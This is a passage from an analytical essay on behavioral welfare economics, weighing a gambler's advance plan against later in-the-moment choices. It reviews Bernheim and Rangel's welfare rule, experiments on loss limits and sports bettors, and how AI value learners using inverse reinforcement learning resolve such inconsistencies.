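Bernheim and Rangel work out what their rule implies for present bias. In the last section's wine example, someone who values future pleasures at 0.6 of present ones would like to commit to waiting two days for a bottle worth 26. Without a commitment, they drink it today, when it is worth 10. Because they took the 10 when the 26 was available, the rule can't rank waiting above drinking the wine now.

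For people who foresee their own behavior, there is an exact test. Let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the pleasure in each period, with no consumption worth 0. As before, β is the weight on the future and δ is ordinary discounting. At the start, the person values a course of events at

U = u₁ + β(δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

Bernheim and Rangel compare this with a harsher valuation, which applies β again for every period of delay:

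W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + …

One course is unambiguously better than another exactly when its W is greater than the other's U. With no ordinary discounting, waiting for the wine has a W of 0.6 × 0.6 × 26, or 9.36. This is less than 10, so waiting is not unambiguously better. If the wine were worth 28 on the third day, W would be 10.08 and waiting would be unambiguously better. The person would then give in tomorrow only for something worth at least 16.8, and 16.8 tomorrow is worth more to them today than 10.

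The test becomes much harder to pass as delays grow. If decisions are daily and β is 0.95, a pleasure 30 days away keeps only about 21% of its value in W. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

They also consider counting only choices that settle everything still open, ignoring decisions that people make in stages. For ordinary saving problems, the best course is then whatever the person would choose at the very first moment. This is because nobody can choose their own past, so later choices don't reveal how the person would now rank courses with different pasts. It doesn't depend on people thinking more clearly at the start. Once a later period arrives, the original course is still among the best, but others may be too.

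### The gambler's two answers

To apply the rule to the gambler, the helper has to treat the moment of choice as a frame rather than as part of the option. The gambler might object that they never contradicted themselves, because leaving as chosen at the door and leaving as chosen at the table are different options. Bernheim and Rangel answer that a helper could then learn nothing from a person's choices. The helper can only offer leaving as chosen by the helper, an option the gambler has never faced. A car's color, by contrast, can be part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car.

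The risk the gambler has already run also stays the same whoever decides about the second bet, so Machina's supporters can include it in the description of each option. But this doesn't remove the contradiction, because the plan was also about what to do after running that risk.

The plan covers the whole evening, while each continuation decision covers only what to do after a win or after a loss. The helper therefore has to compare each decision with the part of the plan for the same situation. The approach includes choices that people would make as well as those they have made, so the plan counts as a choice if the gambler would bind themselves to it given the chance, even if no casino offers that chance.

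| After the first bet | Choice at the door | Choice at the table | Bonus that makes leaving better | Bonus that makes playing on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Leave | Play on | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Won | Play on | Leave | 0.49 | 0.31 |

In both rows the gambler chooses each option once when the other is available, so neither option is unambiguously better, and the helper gets no guidance on the one decision they needed help with.

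We can still measure how far the plan and the later choice disagree. Bernheim gives the example of someone who owns two football tickets and would sell them for as little as $50 in some frames but would want $60 in others. Using the tickets is then worth between $50 and $60 to them. The bonuses in the table, measured in units of one bet and added to the evening's winnings, put similar limits on the gambler's disagreement. With $10 bets, a gambler who has lost the first would rather leave with a $3.40 bonus than play on, whether choosing at the door or at the gambling table. Paying them that bonus to leave therefore makes them unambiguously better off, but forcing them to leave without it does not.

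If we count only choices that settle everything still open, loss-exit is the one best strategy at the door. It is the gambler's favorite there, and the choice at the door is the only one that bears on staying out, which is possible only before the first bet. After the first loss, though, the choice at the table also settles everything still open. That choice contradicts the plan, so leaving and playing on both count as best.

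*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) suggests that choices may be the best available evidence of well-being, that a society may do better if officials can't second-guess them, or that people have a right to determine their own lives. Each of these reasons for respecting choices applies to both the gambler's plan and the later choice, so none of them helps decide between the two.

### What makes a choice a mistake

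Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to exclude choices that rest on a misunderstanding. They call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. Excluding a choice can add rankings but never remove one, because fewer choices are left that could contradict each other.

In a 2016 paper, Bernheim sets two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must have misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and they must have had another option that they would have chosen without the misunderstanding. He imagines Norma, who picks a yellow box because she remembers it holding bananas. It holds pears, and if she had looked again, she would have picked the red box, which holds apples. If Norma opens the yellow box and only says she wishes she had chosen the apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she forgot about the pears, that is evidence of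 a mistake.

A conflict between two choices doesn't show which one is mistaken, or even that either is, as Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) point out in *Behavioral Public Economics*. People may have no fixed preferences and may weigh the same considerations differently each time they decide. Some studies have found that people's decisions vary with the weather, but Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective reason to say that rain distorts those decisions and sunshine doesn't.

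A test of what someone knows can provide better evidence. In one of Bernheim's examples, a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day for 15 days is worth almost exactly the same as a promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone values the two differently and also fails a test on compound interest, the helper can ignore how they value the investment and rely on how they value the promise.

Bernheim also discusses people who bet less on heads after a run of heads because they think tails is due. He suggests renaming the two sides of the coin for every toss, without saying which is which. The odds stay the same, but nobody can tell which side is "due", so the helper should go by the bets people make on the renamed coin. A gambler who plays on after a loss because they think a win is due makes the same error. If they would leave without that belief, the helper can stop counting their later choice to keep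 playing, and then nothing contradicts the plan.

The gambler in the two-round game doesn't make this error. They know that the coin is fair, how much they have lost and that only one bet remains, so they understand where each option leads. A gambler who commits to a binding plan before playing understands that choice equally well. Both choices therefore count, and the helper still can't tell which one shows what the gambler really wants.

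Entering the casino is different, because a naive gambler enters on a wrong forecast of their own play and would stay out if they forecast it correctly. Bernheim and Rangel count a wrong forecast of a choice's consequences as a misunderstanding that justifies removing the choice. Entering without a hard limit therefore meets both conditions for a mistake. So does playing on in a longer game, if the gambler continues only because they wrongly expect to stop soon. The remedy can settle many decisions about whether to keep playing in a real casino, though not the last bet before closing time.

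### In advance or in the moment

When a later choice contradicts a plan, the two choices don't by themselves show which one is the mistake, though a losing gambler's friends may feel that it is obviously the later one. Bernheim and Taubinsky consider a similar case, in which Norma plans to have salad for lunch but orders pizza when lunchtime comes. Many economists would call the pizza a lapse, but one could also say that people overthink their meals in advance and appreciate pizza properly only when it is in front of them.

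Evidence about how people reach their decisions can sometimes favor one account. In earlier work on drug addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used neuroscience to argue that repeated use disrupts how the brain predicts rewards. When an addicted person encounters things they associate with the drug, the brain exaggerates the coming reward, so the helper has reason to ignore choices made at such moments. Bernheim and Taubinsky stress that this mechanism is specific to addiction and doesn't show that wanting something now is generally an error. They prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias" because the latter assumes an error.

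Asking Norma which of her two choices to respect doesn't help. She has to answer before lunch, so her answer is another choice made in advance, and relying on it assumes that choices made in advance are the ones to trust. The same problem arises if the helper asks the gambler at the door whether to enforce the plan.

The helper might instead count how often the gambler makes each choice. Regular gamblers make the same plan before every visit, so the plan may seem to be the more frequent choice. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that frequency can determine which choice shows what the gambler wants. There are many ways to count the occasions on which someone might choose, and they may judge best on a rare occasion.

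### A rule for easy cases?

This rule is least likely to give an answer when someone's choices conflict, which is mostly when people look for such a rule. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if the helper counted every conceivable choice situation, the conflicts might make choice "essentially useless" as a guide. But they prove that the rule approaches the ordinary economic standard as a person's choices approach those of someone with consistent preferences, so small inconsistencies leave only small gaps in the ranking.

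Even large inconsistencies in people's choices sometimes make little difference to which policy is best. Bernheim describes a study in which he and two colleagues looked for the best default contribution rate for American workplace pensions. Many employees stay with the default, as if changing it would cost them a great deal, and it is unclear whether that cost is real or a product of the frame. But only those who change the rate incur the cost, and for them it tends to be low, so the best default is similar however the analyst treats it.

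The gambler's conflict is harder to reduce, because it lasts until almost all of the probability weighting is gone. So the ordinary standard is a good approximation only for a gambler who hardly weights probabilities.

Bernheim also replies that admitting ambiguity is more honest than hiding it. That is good advice for an economist, who can report a range, but a helper beside the table has to decide whether to step in before the next bet, and if they do nothing, the gambler plays. In practice, then, the later choice prevails when the rule gives no answer, although the rule supports playing on no more than leaving.

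### Who decides what counts

Whoever chooses which decisions to remove can determine the result. Rees-Jones (2024) notes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that economists who model unwise decisions sometimes exclude preferences "judged as normatively irrelevant". Someone who disapproves of gambling could dismiss the later choice because the table is exciting, while a casino owner could dismiss the plan because the gambler made it before feeling what was at stake.

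Bernheim's two conditions rule out both moves, since neither excitement nor distance from the table is in itself a misunderstanding. He applies the same standard to other economists. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the price tag includes sales tax, and treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that they hadn't shown this, because their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Seeing it on the tag may have changed what shoppers were thinking about without correcting any error. His approach also requires analysts to state which choices they exclude, so critics can put them back and see whether the conclusion changes.

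This makes the judgments of value easier to see but doesn't remove them. The approach assumes a person's informed choices deserve respect whatever they aim at, and Bernheim and Taubinsky acknowledge that others would exclude sadistic or immoral ones. They sort objections to a choice into four kinds. The person may misunderstand which options they have, misunderstand what the options lead to, fail to pick the best option by their own standard, or have the wrong standard. They don't count having the wrong standard as a source of mistakes.

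This scheme allows objections to errors but not to tastes, and it is hard to say whether probability weighting is an error or a taste. But the gambler's plan and later choice both follow the same weighting formula, so a helper who removes one because of the weighting has to remove the other too. Deciding whether weighting is an error therefore can't show that one is right and the other wrong.

### Would a model do better?

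Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires no theory of how people decide. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that a policy maker who observes inconsistent choices should use such a theory, though they accept that doing so has problems too. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, who independently proposed a relation similar to Bernheim and Rangel's, have modeled how people choose from lists. With a correct model of why people tend to favor options near the top, an observer could work out what they prefer even when reordering the list changes what they pick.

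Bernheim answers that the observer first needs evidence for the model, such as eye-tracking data showing that people overlook items lower on the list. With that evidence, his own approach could exclude choices from long lists and rely on choices between pairs, if order doesn't affect those choices. It would not need a full account of how people read lists.

He also shows that economists can agree on a model and still disagree about welfare. In his example, people take the options that score well enough on one scale and choose the one that scores highest on another. One economist thinks the first scale measures how noticeable an option is and the second how much people want it. Another thinks the reverse. They always predict the same choices, but disagree about which options make people better off.

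The gambler is an even clearer case. A helper with a perfect model of the two-round game still can't judge whether the gambler really wants the second bet without adding an assumption, such as that only the weights at the door matter. In longer games, however, a model can provide evidence of a misunderstanding if it correctly predicts that a gambler who means to stop soon will keep playing.

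## Do people stand by their plans? The evidence

The gambler in the two-round game is a mathematical model, but researchers have also asked thousands of real people how they intend to gamble and then watched what they did. Much of what they found is useful to a helper for predicting the next bet, but not for deciding whether to interfere. To help settle whether the plan or the later choice should have authority, a finding must give a reason to discount one of them. For example, it might show that the choice rested on a misunderstanding, or that it changes even when the money and odds stay the same.

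### Traders who move their own limits

In the 2023 working-paper version of their study, Heimer and colleagues examined the records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage. The customers mostly speculated on exchange rates with borrowed money, and half of their positions lasted 3.6 hours or less. Whenever they opened a position, the brokerage made them set a loss limit and a gain limit, and it closed the position automatically if the price reached either one. Customers could move the limits at any time or close the position by hand.

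Among the traders, 46% usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, which is a loss-exit plan. Another 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% usually kept the brokerage's default of equal distances. When a position was losing money, traders most often responded by moving the loss limit further away. When it was making money, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Counting the borrowed money, the median position started with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

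So the reversal happens outside the laboratory, with people's own money. But nearly a third of the traders usually planned a gain-exit strategy from the start, so taking gains early and holding on to losses didn't depart much from their plan. A trader who moves a limit may also have seen news, or think they have spotted something in the market. Heimer and colleagues consider news unlikely to matter much over a few hours, but acknowledge they can't rule out overconfidence without knowing what traders believed.

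### Twenty-six coin tosses

Betting on a fair coin removes most of these doubts. In July 2021, Heimer and colleagues recruited 295 people online and split them into three groups. One group could stake 50 cents on a single toss. Another received $13 and could stake 50 cents on each of up to 26 tosses, stopping whenever they liked. The third group got the same offer but first named a total loss and a total gain at which they would stop, and the software enforced those limits. The number 26 comes from Barberis's model, in which that many tosses are enough to tempt the median student to gamble.

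Of the people who set hard limits and then chose to play, 84% set loss-exit limits and 7% set gain-exit limits. On average, they would stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. But people who played without limits were 27 percentage points less likely to play beyond the third round if they had won the first toss than if they had lost it. Under the hard limits, players would have been 12 points more likely to play beyond the third round after a first-toss win than after a loss.

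Under the limits, 49% of players would have lost money and 40% would have won, while 36% of those who played without limits lost money and 48% won. The game was fair, so people who played without limits were trading the chance of a large win for a better chance of a small one.

In this comparison, one group planned and another played, so no one was observed breaking their own plan. The comparison would exaggerate the reversal if people who would plan to stop after losses chose not to gamble when they had no limits. Heimer and colleagues checked this by removing people who planned to stop after losses from one group until both groups had the same share of players. The gap between plans and play remained.

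Two limits are also too crude to fully capture even the plan in Barberis's five-round casino. *Eliciting Stopping Times* (Ebert and Voigt, 2023) proposes a way to get people to state a complete plan, covering every round and result. But in simulations by Heimer and colleagues, restricting prospect-theory gamblers to two limits made little difference to what they planned.

One-off lotteries help test whether people set loss-exit limits only because they misunderstand what the limits will do. Heimer and colleagues offered 148 people a choice between $3 for certain, a lottery resembling people's plans (a 40% chance of $6, otherwise $1), and a lottery resembling their actual play (a 60% chance of $5, otherwise nothing). Both lotteries pay $3 on average and are equally variable. About 59% of people chose the lottery resembling the plans, 18% the one resembling actual play, and 24% the certain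 $3. In a separate experiment, telling people that every pair of limits would average out to zero made no difference to how many of them played.

These two results bear on which choice has authority, because they suggest that many planners understood what they were asking for and liked it. But many people also take the risk in the later choice when it is presented as a single gamble, where someone who is 1 down with one bet left must choose between a certain loss and a fair bet that could make the loss larger. Presenting each decision as a single gamble therefore gives no reason to discount either one.

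### Wanting to be held to it

A gambler who foresees abandoning their plan will accept the first bet only if something holds them to the plan. Heimer and colleagues therefore looked at how many people accepted the first bet.

| Version of the experiment | Single toss | 26 tosses, no limits | 26 tosses, hard limits | 26 tosses, soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-cent stakes | 61% | 82% | 95% | not tested |
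| 10-cent stakes | 68% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| 10-cent stakes, no money handed over first | 39% | 67% | 79% | not tested |

In the main experiment, hard limits raised entry by 13 points. Heimer and colleagues conclude that a significant share of people know they would abandon their plans and value a limit that stops them.

The last column makes this harder to accept. In the soft-limit version, 149 people named their limits knowing there was an even chance that the software would enforce them. They then learned that it wouldn't, and decided whether to play. Almost as many played as with hard limits. If people had wanted limits because they bind, far fewer should have played with soft ones. Heimer and colleagues describe an "illusion of commitment", in which people overestimate how well a limit they can override will restrain them. Thinking about limits may also draw people's attention to an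 attractive pattern of results they hadn't considered, in which case part of the 13 points comes from the plan's appeal rather than a wish to be held to it.

Of the people who reached a soft limit, 80.7% kept playing. Most of the limits they reached were loss limits, and in 56% of those cases the player kept overriding the limit until the last round. These people had set their limits only a few minutes earlier, so here at least the same person made the plan and broke it. Some also seem to have played on past a gain limit. That looks more like a simple wish to keep playing than what the theory predicts, which is that gamblers take gains early.

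If the demand for hard limits is genuine, it shows that people would actually choose the plan and not only intend it, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires. It doesn't show that the plan is the better choice, because the earlier self is the one asking for the limit. Nobody in these experiments asked people who had reached a hard limit what they would pay to have it lifted, and some would presumably have paid something.

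The soft limits are better evidence about the decision to enter. About eight more people in every hundred entered with soft limits than with none, and most people who reached a limit ignored it. If those extra players entered because they expected to stop, they wrongly predicted their own behavior, and a helper can discount a choice based on that kind of misunderstanding.

### Asking again after the first toss

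Heimer and colleagues wanted to know which choices should count, but saw that they couldn't settle this with prospect theory. They borrowed Bernheim and Taubinsky's idea of changing how a decision is presented, while keeping the options the same, to see which choice people still make.

In this test, 160 people decided whether to play, and those who played saw the first toss. They then named the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, including that toss, and the software enforced these limits. Gain limits averaged 3.34 times the loss limits among people who had won the toss and 2.36 times among people who had lost it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had just lost still set loss-exit limits. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for judging welfare by the plan, and call later departures from it "costly deviations".

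But a naive prospect-theory gambler would answer the same way. Suppose the gambler from the two-round game is 1 down, has plenty of rounds left, and must name limits on the total.

| Limits named when 1 down | Value to the gambler |
|---|---|
| Leave now | −1.400 |
| Stop at 5 down or 2 up | −1.391 |
| Stop at 2 down or 5 up | −0.447 |

(These values assume no closing time. With 25 rounds left, as in the experiment, the plan in the last row would reach one of its limits about 96% of the time.)

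The gambler much prefers the loss-exit limits. If they fall to 2 down and can choose again, leaving has a value of −2.705, while stopping at 3 down or 5 up has a value of −1.257, so they choose a new loss limit and carry on. This gambler will name loss-exit limits every time someone asks, but will abandon them whenever they are free to. Asking about limits prompts a new plan, which prospect theory predicts will resemble the old one. The answers therefore don't show that the later self agrees with the plan on the disputed decision of whether to stop when they reach the limit.

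Most people in the experiment were far from having to decide whether to leave at their loss limit. The average hard limit in the main study equaled more than eight lost tosses, so after a single loss the typical plan was to keep playing. Someone who sets a limit of eight after losing one toss hasn't confirmed that they will want to leave after losing eight.

The test also changes what people can choose. Heimer and colleagues say the options are the same in both versions, since a person can leave now or keep playing. But someone who plays one toss at a time can decide again before the next, while someone who names limits is committed for up to 25 more tosses. A person could sensibly want to continue in one version and leave in the other. By contrast, Chetty and his colleagues left shoppers' options unchanged when they added sales tax to price tags.

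In a cleaner version, players would choose a limit only when one toss remained. A player who was 1 down would say whether the most they were willing to lose in total was 1 or 2, with no further plans to make. The gambler in our example would say 2. If real people tended to say 1 but took the bet when simply offered it, their choice would depend on the wording alone. We would still need a reason to trust one wording over the other. Heimer and colleagues suggest a reason, citing psychological work on gamblers who pay too much attention to what has already happened. They didn't measure attention, though players in the version without limits did see their running total after every toss.

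In the test, people who had just lost, and who could name any limits they liked, set their loss limits well below their gain limits. This counts against one argument a helper might make for overriding the later self, that losing puts people into a state where they no longer care about limiting their losses. The conflict between plan and later choice seems to depend less on whether someone has lost than on whether they are choosing a course of action or a single bet. This gives some support to defenders of the plan, who can say that people endorse its general shape whenever they think beyond the next toss.

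Heimer and colleagues also estimate what the reversal costs. Some simulated gamblers would pay up to 1.66 times the stake on one toss for a device that held them to their plan, and playing without it costs some naive gamblers the equivalent of up to two stakes. The researchers value the results from the starting point, using the earlier self's weights, so both figures assume that the plan is right.

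### People who plan the opposite

Loss-exit plans are less universal than these results suggest. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Prize-Probability Tradeoff in Stopping Problems*, Antler and Arad gave 114 students at Tel Aviv University 36 choices between binding pairs of gain and loss limits. Each choice had five pairs: two with a larger gain limit, two with a larger loss limit, and one with equal limits. Many students chose the same type of pair throughout, and more of them favored a larger loss limit, which is a gain-exit plan, than a larger gain limit.

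Antler and Arad think the odds may be the main reason their results differ from those of Heimer and colleagues. None of Antler and Arad's bets were fair. In the first half of their experiment, the chance of winning each bet was 18 in 37, the same as betting on red at a European roulette table. With fair bets, someone who will stop at a loss of 20 has a 67% chance of reaching a gain of 10 first and a 40% chance of reaching a gain of 30 first. At 18 in 37, those chances fall to 48% and 14%. The larger gain takes more bets to reach, so the small disadvantage on each bet reduces its chance more. Students did choose gain-exit limits more often when the odds were against them than when the odds were in their favor.

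This matters because casinos don't offer fair bets. If most casino gamblers plan to take small gains and tolerate large losses, and then do so, their plans match their choices and the helper has no conflict to resolve. But the brokerage's customers also faced unfavorable odds, and more of them planned loss-exit than gain-exit, although they may not have realized how poor the odds were. The helper therefore can't assume that a gambler has a loss-exit plan, and will have to ask.

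The students' reasoning weakens the best argument for the earlier self's plan, which was that only a planner considers the whole range of possible results. Antler and Arad found that most students seemed to choose a broad priority, either large prizes or a good chance of winning, and stick to it almost regardless of the exact probabilities. A two-step rule like this accounted for the choices of 69% of the students in the main group, and prospect theory accounted for 33%; some students fit both equally well. Other students, who were shown the chance of winning for every pair of limits, paid more attention to the details but still favored the larger loss limit overall. So a person can hold a firm plan without having come close to considering the whole range of results.

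Results from earlier experiments also conflict on what people plan. According to Heimer and colleagues, Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer found in 2003 that people planned to bet more after a loss than after a gain, while Eduardo Andrade and Ganesh Iyer in 2009 and Matteo Ploner in 2017 found the reverse. All three experiments used only two rounds. Barkan and Busemeyer, like Ploner, made everyone take the first bet, so their participants included people who would have preferred not to bet and had no plan that made the first bet attractive. Andrade and Iyer let people revise their plans, so participants had less reason to state their plans carefully.

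In all three experiments, people took more risk after a loss than after a gain. Their choices after a loss are therefore easier to predict than the plans they state beforehand, but those choices can still be bad.

### What the loss does

A helper who knew why people keep gambling after losing might be able to tell whether doing so was a mistake. *Gambling for redemption* compares three explanations. People might think that a win is due after bad luck, which is the gambler's fallacy. The loss might have shifted the reference point from which they value further gains and losses. Or they might have a target, such as breaking even, and keep gambling because they can reach it only by winning.

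In three experiments, people were more likely to gamble after an unfortunate event than after a fortunate one, although their prospects were otherwise the same. The explanation based on a target best fitted most people's choices.

The gambler's fallacy doesn't explain most of this behavior, so the case for discounting the later choice as a mistake now looks weak for most people. But the result doesn't help defenders of the later choice who rely on Hammond's argument that only what can still happen should count, because people who gamble to make up for bad luck are letting the past affect a choice between the same prospects. A defender could reply that these people want to end the evening level for its own sake, and that this can still happen. The helper would then have to decide whether getting even is worth having in itself, which an experiment can't settle.

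Work by Alex Imas, one of Heimer's co-authors, gives a stronger reason to doubt that the later choice shows what a gambler really wants. In 2016 he proposed that people respond differently to a loss they have already paid (a realized loss) than to one they haven't (a paper loss). According to Heimer and colleagues, his experiments found that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. In the two-round game, the gambler's decision would then depend on when the casino collects, even though the odds and the final amounts of money stay the same. A gambler who is 1 down would play on if the casino waits until the end, but go home if it collects the 1 before the second round and they reset their reference point.

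Having just paid for a loss can make a gambler want to leave rather than play on, which bears on how much authority the later choice should have. A helper can no longer say that the later self simply wants to keep playing, and the later choice looks less like a settled preference. This doesn't show that the plan should take priority, since someone might think that paying closes an episode and properly changes how a person should feel about the loss.

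Other experiments show that people start afresh, as Machina's critics assumed. In 1998 Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden separately tested four principles that together keep an expected-utility maximizer's choices consistent over time. People broke only the principle that it shouldn't matter whether they decide before or after an earlier chance event. They followed the principle that outcomes that are no longer possible shouldn't affect their choice. This supports the model's description of the naive gambler, but it doesn't show that the gambler is right to ignore the risk they have already run.

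The cause of the reversal is still uncertain. In *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, Dertwinkel-Kalt (2023) derives both plans to stop when losing and later revisions of those plans from salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out by contrast. A helper who hopes to correct the gambler's preferences needs to choose between the theories, because each attributes the distortion to a different source, but a helper who only wants to know whether the gambler will play on may not need to.

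Behavior alone can also mislead someone trying to infer a plan. *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* uses records of two-player online poker tournaments. Skilled players were more likely than others to stop when ahead, and they played worse while chasing losses. They may have had an income target and meant to keep playing until they reached it. If so, they were following their plan when they stopped ahead. But the records would look the same for a player who had intended to leave after losing and failed to.

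### Bettors who expect to break even

Most of these experiments used small stakes and known odds. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, studied frequent sports bettors, who don't know their true chance of winning. Participants linked their betting accounts to the study and answered three surveys over two months, so the researchers could compare what they said with what they did.

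To measure overoptimism, Brown and colleagues asked participants to predict their returns and compared the predictions with the actual returns in their accounts. On average, people expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet. About one person in ten overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents on the dollar, while 9% were too pessimistic. People who combined several bets into one that pays only if all of them win were especially overoptimistic.

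Brown and colleagues measured self-control less directly, by offering participants a "Bet Less Bonus", a payment for reducing future betting, and finding out how much they valued it. Someone who is content with how much they will bet values the bonus for the money, after allowing for the bets they would give up. Someone who expects to bet more than they would like also values it as an incentive to bet less. Participants were willing to pay 12% more for the bonus than they would have been without any self-control problem. The researchers found no sign that participants' predictions of their own betting were too low.

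Brown and colleagues converted both biases into equivalent changes in the price of betting and found that overoptimism was much larger. The average participant took no account of the expected cost of betting, while demand for restraint was modest. Overoptimism is easier in sports betting than in a lottery, because skill can in principle beat the bookmaker and fans hear confident predictions all week. The participants were better educated than weekly sports bettors in general and showed less bias on survey questions, so both biases may be larger in the wider population.

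People can correctly forecast how much they will bet in total, which is what Brown and colleagues asked, while being wrong about whether they will stop after a loss, so the finding about self-control can be consistent with the way people ignored their soft limits. Brown and colleagues also treat people's advance wishes as correct from the start, because they define a self-control problem as betting more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. The 12% therefore measures how strongly those wishes differ from what people expect to do. Participants who could set binding limits often didn't, including many who thought they had a self-control problem. Their survey answers suggest that some wanted to stay flexible, so the demand for commitment looks weaker than it did with coin tosses.

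Overoptimism is a false belief about money, so it gives a helper a much firmer reason to discount a bet, but no reason to prefer the plan. Participants made their predictions in a survey before they bet, and were still too optimistic by 7.5 cents on the dollar. A bettor who bases a budget on such a prediction will underestimate how much their betting will cost. Brown and colleagues showed some participants a summary of their past results, but this didn't make them less optimistic. On average, they already knew how they had done and expected to do better next time.

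## What a value learner assumes when it picks a self

Researchers can ask gamblers what they plan to do and then watch them play. A value learner, an AI system that infers what a person wants from their behavior or statements, often has only a record of what people did. Before it can infer anything from that record, its designers have to specify how wants lead to behavior.

The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers assign a number, called a reward, to each thing that can happen, and the software looks for the behavior that gets the most reward. The inverse method infers the reward from the behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward to pursue.

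Many learners assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people mostly choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options have similar expected rewards. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × expected reward), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. The learner then picks the reward that makes the observed choices most likely.

This assumption already favors one of the gambler's selves. Suppose the learner sees the gambler choose loss-exit at the door over playing both rounds regardless, then sees them lose the first bet and play on. Let d be the expected reward of playing on after a loss, minus that of leaving. At the table, the whole of d depends on the choice. At the door only half of it does, because the gambler may win the first bet and never face the question. The chance of seeing both choices is

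1/(1 + e^(−βd)) × 1/(1 + e^(βd/2))

which is highest when βd is about 0.84. The learner therefore concludes that the gambler prefers to play on, and would do so about 70% of the time. It treats the plan as the likelier slip, and it would need to see the plan twice to cancel out one bet at the table. Whoever picked the formula probably never considered how much authority a plan should have.

### Donuts and discounting

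In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that models people as liable to break their plans. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and eats there instead. Her walk makes little sense whichever place she prefers, since another branch of the donut store is closer to where she started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the temptation.

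The model explains both walks with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated, but both can have the same utilities for the two places. The learner infers those utilities together with k, the person's beliefs, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated.

In another example, someone eats at the donut store twice and at the café once. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts, but this learner, which allows for it, assigns a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. This is fairly weak support for the learner's answer, since the margin includes an even split, and the researchers want a better standard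 than other people's guesses.

The model defines what a person wants as undiscounted utility and treats discounting as a fault in how they pursue it. Its designers built in this assumption, so the learner cannot infer from any sequence of meals that impatience is part of what Alice wants.

Removing Alice's fault leaves a utility that agrees with the plan she made at a distance. The gambler's case is different because the gambler weights probabilities unevenly both before entering and while playing. The designer has to decide whether this weighting is part of the reward or a fault. If it is a fault, removing it supports neither the plan to enter nor the plan to leave after a loss.

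Researchers who borrow from prospect theory draw this line in different places. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a "prospect bias" that changes how a person values gains and losses but not how they weight probabilities, and they treat this bias as a fault. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, separate the reward from both the way users value gains and losses and the way they weight probabilities. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and artificial users compare its possible actions. But they score the robot by the user's full valuation, which includes the probability weighting, so the robot has to respect that weighting even though it isn't part of the reward.

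Tung and colleagues found that when users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that allowed for prospect theory. They suggest that the expected-utility learner explains people's attitudes to risk by distorting the reward. The two-round game shows how that can happen.

### Four learners, one gambler

Suppose four value learners have data on which options a gambler chooses and how strongly the gambler prefers each one. The first fits a reward to the plans the gambler makes before starting to play, and the second fits a reward to the later decisions about whether to continue. Both assume the gambler maximizes expected utility. The third uses the prospect-theory formula and treats its probability weighting as error. The fourth keeps a separate reward for each moment. All four set the reward for breaking even at 0.

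| Learner | Win 2 | Win 1 | Lose 1 | Lose 2 | Advice at the door | Advice when 1 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to plans | 2.07 | 0.71 | −0.99 | −2.90 | Enter, follow loss-exit | Leave |
| Fitted to continuation decisions | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.40 | −1.91 | Enter, follow gain-exit | Play on |
| Treats weighting as error | 1.93 | 1.00 | −1.40 | −2.70 | Stay out | Play on |
| Separate reward for each moment | as the plans row at the door, as the continuation row at the table | | | | None yet | None yet |

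The learner fitted to plans gives all five plans the same values the gambler does, so the plans would not reveal a problem. But it wrongly models the gambler's liking for long shots as a strong desire for large wins. It values a win of 2 at 2.07 and a win of 1 at 0.71, a ratio of nearly three to one. Offered 1 for certain or a 40% chance of 2, the gambler would take the certain 1. The learner would recommend the gamble, because 40% of 2.07 is about 0.83, which is more than 0.71.

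The learner fitted to continuation decisions makes the opposite mistake. Because the gambler risks losing 2 to avoid losing 1, it infers that the larger loss is only about a third worse. Under that estimate, gain-exit is worth +0.022, so the gambler should enter and play the strategy they ranked last before entering.

Watching more evenings would only make this learner more confident, because a naive gambler does exactly what the learner predicts. The learner would have to ask the gambler to find out that they entered with a different strategy in mind.

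The learner that treats weighting as error gives the same advice as the helper who removed only the weighting. Its designers could cite *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025), which traces the weighting curve to how people mentally represent probabilities. Like Frydman and Jin's work, the paper leaves open whether the weighting is an error or a preference.

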